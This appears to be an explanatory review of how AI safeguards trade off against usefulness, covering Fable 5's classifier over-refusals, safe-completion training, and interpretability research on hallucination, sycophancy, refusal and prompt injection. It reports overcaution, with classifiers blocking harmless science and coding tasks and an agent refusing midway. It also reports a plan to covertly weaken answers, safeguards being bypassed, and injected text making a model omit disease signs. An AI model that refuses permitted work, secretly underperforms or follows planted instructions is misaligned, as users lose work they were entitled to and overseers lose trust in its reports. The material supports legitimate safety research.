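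A model that refused all role-play would close that route but lose much of its value for fiction and training exercises. A fictional villain can threaten to poison a city without giving a workable recipe, so the flexibility users want doesn't require harmful content. The three safest models in the Huawei study were all reasoning models, and the researchers attribute their safety to their ability to reason about and reflect on requests. But Yan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on made several models more compliant with harmful requests, so reasoning probably helps only if developers train the model to use it for safety.

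### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the two share the same underlying model. They differed in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked Fable's conversations for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Developers who used Fable through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had switched this fallback on.

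The testing company Vals AI scored Fable both ways, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports the results.

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused requests | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall measure of economically useful tasks | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science questions, Fable dropped from second place to 94th because it refused to answer many of them, not because it had lost knowledge. The 38-point gap consists of questions that Fable refused and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, then answered correctly, so a user with the fallback still got right answers to nearly all the science questions.

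The overall index barely moved because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. The average loss is the share of tasks that Fable refuses multiplied by the share of those that the fallback would have solved. Almost nothing changes for a lawyer or an accountant, but a biologist could lose most of the product, since Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of sessions have a fallback, which is an average over all these users. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its own index, mostly science questions.

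How much a user loses when a request is blocked also depends on which model, if any, answers instead. Fable's classifiers blocked every task on ProgramBench, a programming test. Mythos scored 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A user switched to Opus 4.8 would lose about five points relative to Mythos, but a user with no fallback would get none of the tasks done.

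Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers flag anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic chose a larger margin for Fable than for any earlier launch, and the classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. This made Fable less useful to biologists, but the company says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers.

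These safeguards protect against misuse, in which a person wants the model to do harm. They don't stop a model from cheating on a test, deleting a colleague's file or flattering its user. The results for Fable therefore show the drawbacks of restricting dangerous knowledge, but give little evidence about the drawbacks of making a model follow its user's intentions.

Some of the drawbacks don't appear in any score. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts and Fable's outputs for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable. Anthropic also first planned to make Fable less effective for work on developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Users couldn't have known whether a weak answer had been weakened deliberately. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of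 traffic. Mowshowitz records that it dropped the plan within 48 hours, and such requests now go to an Opus model.

### How Fable's restrictions changed

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models, trained a new classifier, and restored Fable on 1 July. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

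Mercor, which publishes tests of professional work, found that the restored Fable scored 54.8% on its software engineering benchmark, roughly ten points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the new classifier removed about half of Fable's lead. Results on office work for professional services hardly changed. Blocking this technique may have improved safety only slightly, because in Anthropic's own tests several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities.

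In August, however, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology requests to block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, but still handed virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic says that harmful requests still generally trigger the classifier. If so, safety did not require blocking most of the harmless requests that the classifier had blocked.

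Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming agent could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. That figure combines the effects of more precise classifiers and a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code to exploit them. The policy change accepts some additional risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, whereas more precise classifiers can reduce interruptions without adding risk.

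The losses remained concentrated in a few fields. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting every task with a fallback as a failure lowered the overall index from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks triggered a fallback, the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. LatchBio tested the model on biological data analysis and found that it still refused harmless tasks, often after it had started work. In a typical case, the agent had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before it refused, and without a fallback the user loses that work.

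Anthropic now gives some vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions in their field. Vetting addresses the problem of identical requests by adding information about who is asking. The programme at first admitted only US organisations, and scientists outside it still get the restricted version.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A company can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

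The model then scores ten points lower on that skill. The loss affects defenders as well as attackers, because a security team testing its own network needs the same knowledge. A verification programme can't restore what the model never learned. But the protection doesn't depend on a classifier. This matters when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave a classifier out.

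The protection in this example is also modest, because a model that scores 80% could still do a lot of harm. The useful and dangerous abilities also partly overlap. Some of the model's hacking ability would probably come from general skill at programming and reasoning, which the developer could hardly remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

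OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes the method the company introduced with GPT-5, which scores the answer instead. Training penalises answers that break the safety rules, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are.

Someone who asks how a common household poison affects the body could be a frightened parent or a poisoner. A model that has to classify the request as safe or harmful must guess, and will sometimes fail the parent or help the poisoner. A model trained to give safe completions can describe the symptoms and say when to call for emergency help, but leave out doses and ways of avoiding detection. This answer gives a parent nearly everything they need, and the model doesn't have to guess who is asking.

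OpenAI found that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Safety improved most clearly on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Controlled experiments that changed only the safety training gave similar results. They are better evidence than a comparison of two products, and they suggest that some over-refusal came from training the model to either comply or refuse. The newer training helps less when a legitimate user, such as a virologist, needs exactly the dangerous detail.

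Classifiers can also be much more precise than Fable's were at launch. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier system, aimed mainly at chemical weapons, on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power. Fable 5 came out months later and still blocked far more, mainly because Anthropic considered the model more dangerous and chose to block almost a whole field instead of a narrow set of weapons questions.

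The low refusal rates need the same caution as the Vals Index because they are averages over all traffic. If one message in 200 concerns the restricted field, refusing 0.05% of all messages could mean refusing one in ten in that field. A chemist deciding whether to rely on such a model would need the refusal rate for chemistry.

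## Whether the three failures share machinery inside the model

Developers usually test safeguards against hallucination, prompt injection and misalignment separately, but the failures resemble one another. A model invents a birthday when the user asks for one, obeys an instruction contained in an email, and praises a bad plan when its author hopes for praise. One internal tendency to go along with whatever the input seems to call for could explain all three. If the same tendency makes a model helpful, that would support the strongest version of the claim, that one capacity produces both the usefulness and the failures.

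Researchers look for such tendencies in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and at each layer every token has a list of thousands of numbers. Attention heads update the list with information from earlier tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons then update it further.

Some behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the model's activations. Researchers find this direction by averaging the activations over texts that show the behaviour, doing the same for texts that don't, and subtracting one average from the other. Anthropic's *assistant axis* links assistant-like behaviour in several open models to a single direction, associated with helpful, professional characters.

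Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + r × v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction and r is the strength. If h is (3, 1), v is (0.6, −0.8) and r is 2, the new activations, h + rv, are (4.2, −0.6). A negative r pushes the model away from the behaviour. Steering needs no retraining, and an operator can change its strength at any time.

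Steering can also provide causal evidence. If changing certain neurons changes how often a model makes things up, those neurons have some influence on it, whereas finding that they are active whenever the model makes things up shows only a correlation.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters the same trivia questions ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the words of the answer, then trained a simple classifier to recognise false answers from these contributions. A penalty made the classifier use as few neurons as possible.

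The classifier needed at most 35 of every 100,000 neurons. On new trivia questions, its accuracy was between 70% and 84%, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on questions about things that don't exist, except on Llama 3.1 8B, where its accuracy was 43%, below the 51% for random neurons.

To test whether these neurons affect behaviour, the researchers multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, relied on false information given in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it, and answered harmful requests in jailbreaks. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request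 at the expense of truth or safety.

This is causal evidence linking the neurons that predict hallucination to sycophancy and jailbreaks. One of the tests also suggests why the tendency to comply could be useful. In the test with false information in the prompt, the compliance rate is the benchmark's own accuracy score, because the benchmark gives credit for answering from the supplied text. Someone who asks about a company's new policy needs a model that does this, even if its training data described the old one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping a model helpful.

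The classifiers also worked on the pretrained versions of the models, and post-training had changed the chosen neurons relatively little. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues that hallucination begins in pretraining. The evidence is correlational, though, because the researchers measured the neurons' activity in the pretrained models but did not alter it.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the work on two 4-billion-parameter models. They could again predict hallucination from a few neurons, very well on biomedical questions but only slightly better than chance on one set of general questions. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the activations of 19 of the 22 chosen neurons closely tracked those of neurons the classifier had left out. When they ranked the neurons using a different penalty, at most a quarter of the original choices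 were still among the top ones. The chosen neurons therefore seem to be a somewhat arbitrary sample from a larger group.

Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The effect specific to the chosen neurons was therefore a drop of about one percentage point. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have abstained more often instead of making more errors. Cavus and colleagues didn't test over-compliance, so the most important claim in *H-Neurons* still rests on the original experiments.

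### How a model decides whether to answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower problem of why models answer questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Before choosing its first token, a model scores every candidate. Nguyen and colleagues define a margin as the highest score of any token that starts an answer minus the highest score of any token that starts an abstention. If these scores are 14 and 11, the margin is 3 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

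Each attention head and each block of neurons adds to the margin or subtracts from it. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached a dial to each one and trained the dials to produce the right decisions. They also applied pressure first to turn all the dials up, then to turn them all down. The components whose dials resisted the pressure form the circuit, which is typically about 5% of all components.

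In all ten models, the components that favour answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. If, for example, the early components add 9 points to the margin in favour of answering and the late ones subtract 6, the model still answers, even though some of its components have responded to the lack of information.

The table shows the results when the researchers amplified each side of the circuit up to threefold, and when they trained a small separate network to decide from the circuit's activity whether to answer. False answers are the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered, and false abstentions are the share of answerable questions that it declined.

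| Change | False answers | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Amplify components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Let a small network decide | about 25% | 12.7% |

The false-answer rate in the last row is calculated from the network's overall accuracy of 81.4%, assuming half of the questions had answers.

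Amplifying either side reduces one error but increases the other, as does changing the reward for abstention in training. The small network reduces both errors, so it improves the tradeoff itself. A similar network that read random components did no better than the unaided model, which suggests that the circuit contains information the model does not use.

Removing the components that favour answering is a poor alternative, because the margin then distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones much less well. These components therefore also help the model judge what it can answer. This is causal evidence that a failure and a useful ability depend on some of the same parts, but it covers only the decision to answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, sycophancy or prompt injection.

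### How steering affects usefulness

Steering for one behaviour can also damage unrelated abilities. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived limits on how much alignment a model gains and how much helpfulness it loses as the steering gets stronger.

Let B be the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and let B₀ be its value without steering. At strength r,

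B ≥ tanh(s × r + artanh B₀)

where s measures how effectively the steering separates the two kinds of answer. In terms of odds, this means that steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(2sr).

Let P be the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and P₀ its value without steering. Then

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + k²r²/2))

where k measures how much noise the steering adds to the scores of possible answers, and c, which is at most 1, measures how tight the limit is when there is no steering.

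The first result requires that a flat boundary in the model's final layer separates aligned from misaligned answers, and that steering pushes towards the aligned side by some minimum amount. The second requires that, on questions unrelated to the target behaviour, the push acts like random noise on the scores of the most likely answers. It also holds only with some probability, which is at least 80% if ten tokens account for most of the model's output probability.

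Suppose a model gives aligned answers to 25% of harmful requests and correct answers to 80% of ordinary questions. Let s be 1, k be 0.5 and c be 1. The values of s and k are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues found by fitting their curves to real models. Their fitted values of c were at most 0.5, so the actual limit on correct answers is looser than in this example.

| Strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers, at most |
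|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 79.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 57% |

For a small steering strength r, the gain in alignment is roughly proportional to r and the loss of correct answers to r². In this example, doubling r from 0.5 to 1 about doubles the gain, from 23 points to 46, and quadruples the loss, from half a point to two. At higher strengths, the gain levels off while the loss keeps growing. Going from 2 to 4 adds five points of alignment and removes 16 points of accuracy.

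Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B towards and away from harmful and racist answers, and found curves of roughly these shapes. Steering at a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the balance of answers, and it moderately reduced performance on multiple-choice questions. The experiments show that steering caused this loss, but the theory attributes it to noise from a crude intervention. The theory doesn't imply that refusing harmful requests and knowing international law, one of the subjects tested, compete for the same machinery. The researchers note that further training doesn't necessarily add this kind of noise.

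More refined steering methods have the same problem. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of controlling a model, including prompting and retraining, on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models to express a given concept, then checked fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and refusals. Stronger steering generally brought more side effects. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage. Steering helps researchers study a model's machinery, but its side effects therefore exaggerate what a developer has to give up to change a behaviour.

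### When more truthful answers weaken refusals

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a side effect that connects two of the failures. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues trained a small addition to Llama 3 8B to give wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and used the result as a hallucination direction. They then steered the model in the opposite direction and tested it on two sets of harmful requests.

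| Strength of steering towards truth | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The model became more accurate, but most of that gain came at strengths that also eliminated many of its refusals. Two published methods for making models more truthful also increased harmful answers.

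Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage that steering towards truth does to refusals to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal. When they interfered with the 20 heads that overlapped most and strengthened heads unrelated to refusal, the model gave many more harmful answers. This is causal evidence that the overlapping heads support refusal. It is weaker evidence that steering towards truth does its damage through those heads, since strong steering can disrupt many things at once.

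They also tried to separate the two functions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, to find features connected with refusal but not hallucination. They protected these features while further training the model on common-sense questions by removing part of each update, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues did to protect helpfulness.

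| Further training of Llama 3 8B | Average accuracy | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% harmful examples added | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected, with 10% harmful examples added | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

The ordinary method is LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Protecting the refusal features prevented nearly all of the damage to refusals but lowered accuracy by between one and two points. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 36.5% and the model trained with ordinary LoRA scored 33.2%, so protecting refusals did not make the model less truthful.

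Two functions can therefore share attention heads and still be largely separable. But the protected training also used 200 harmful prompts from a safety benchmark, which may account for some of the improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the protection during further training but not during steering towards truth, so they haven't shown that it removes the conflict in their first table.

Safeguards for other risks often have side effects like this. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models with defences against harmful content, bias or leaks of private data. In 77.1% of 166 tests, a defence significantly changed a risk it didn't target, usually for the worse. Testing a model with direct questions could miss the change, sometimes making the model look safe when a determined attempt to extract private data would have succeeded.

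In five cases where a defence had increased another risk, Meng and colleagues identified neurons with opposite effects on the two risks and froze them during training. Freezing them offset 35% to 196% of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original goal. A figure above 100% means the other risk ended lower than before the defence. These tests didn't include hallucination or prompt injection, but they suggest that some interactions between safeguards come from how developers train them.

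### The missing evidence on prompt injection

No published study appears to measure prompt injection together with hallucination or misalignment in the same model to test whether they share internal causes. The closest test in *H-Neurons* used false information in the prompt, but accepting a false statement about Marie Curie is different from following a stranger's instruction to forward a file.

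Research on how models process planted instructions shows a pattern similar to the commit-abstain circuit. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave models the role of a customer service agent and tested them with messages that tried to make them abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, the main model in the experiments, a classifier could recognise an attack from the activations in early layers, but interventions had almost no effect on whether the model complied until they were applied at about layer 19. Only the intervention result is causal, because the classifier shows just that early activations correlate with attacks. The attacks were in the user's own message, which makes them closer to jailbreaks than to instructions hidden in an email.

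*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tested prompt injections on Gemma 3 in medical tasks, using written descriptions of the model's internal state. In one attack, the injected text made the model leave out signs of disease. An AI judge that couldn't see the input detected the attack in 49 of 50 cases from the descriptions, but in only two from the model's answers. This is correlational evidence that information about an attack can be present inside a model even when its answers show no sign of it.

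In both hallucination and prompt injection, a model can contain a warning signal that doesn't determine its behaviour. The two signals could still be in separate parts of the model. To find out, researchers could amplify the neurons from *H-Neurons* or the answering side of the commit-abstain circuit, then measure how often an agent follows planted instructions and how often it follows legitimate ones.

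### One tendency or several?

If a single tendency to comply caused both hallucination and harmful answers, reducing one should reduce the other. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that amplifying neurons that predict hallucination generally increased harmful answers. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that steering away from false answers increased harmful ones. Both groups tested Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so model size can't explain the disagreement.

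The two groups may have studied different kinds of false statement. Gao and colleagues chose trivia questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, probably because it didn't know the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as saying something false despite having access to the correct fact. A model can avoid the first kind by holding back more often, but to avoid the second it has to say more of what it knows. Refusals also hold information back, so making a model more forthcoming could plausibly weaken them.

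Other evidence points to separate mechanisms. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) built separate steering for hallucination and sycophancy in two models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. For each failure, they chose attention heads whose removal reduced it, and the two sets of heads hardly overlapped. On a scale where 100 means no overlap, the smaller model scored 97.6 and the larger 85.7. Without steering, the smaller model gave in to pressure in 570 of 600 conversations. With steering, it usually held out longer.

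Even sycophancy may have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that one form depended on identifiable attention heads, while two others relied on mechanisms spread more widely through the model.

However, overlap doesn't reliably show whether two failures share machinery. Cavus and colleagues showed that a search can pick one neuron from a group of near-duplicates, so two searches could choose different neurons even if both failures depended on the same group. Similar steering directions don't establish a shared cause either. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and scored their responses for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested affected each other, but the similarity of the directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects.

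Many effects also weren't mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. If a single mechanism controlled both behaviours, the two effects would usually have the same sign.

Ong and colleagues also found that one pattern, a shift between brief and elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Two failures may therefore change together simply because steering makes a model say more, which gives it more chances to invent facts and to elaborate on a harmful request. Researchers who find such a link would need to compare it with the effect of steering for longer answers before attributing it to compliance.

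The current evidence favours several partly overlapping mechanisms over a single one, at least in small models. It's less clear whether this holds for the models most people use. Gao and colleagues included a model with 70 billion parameters in their tests, and found that amplifying the chosen neurons affected the three larger models less, on average, than the three smaller ones.
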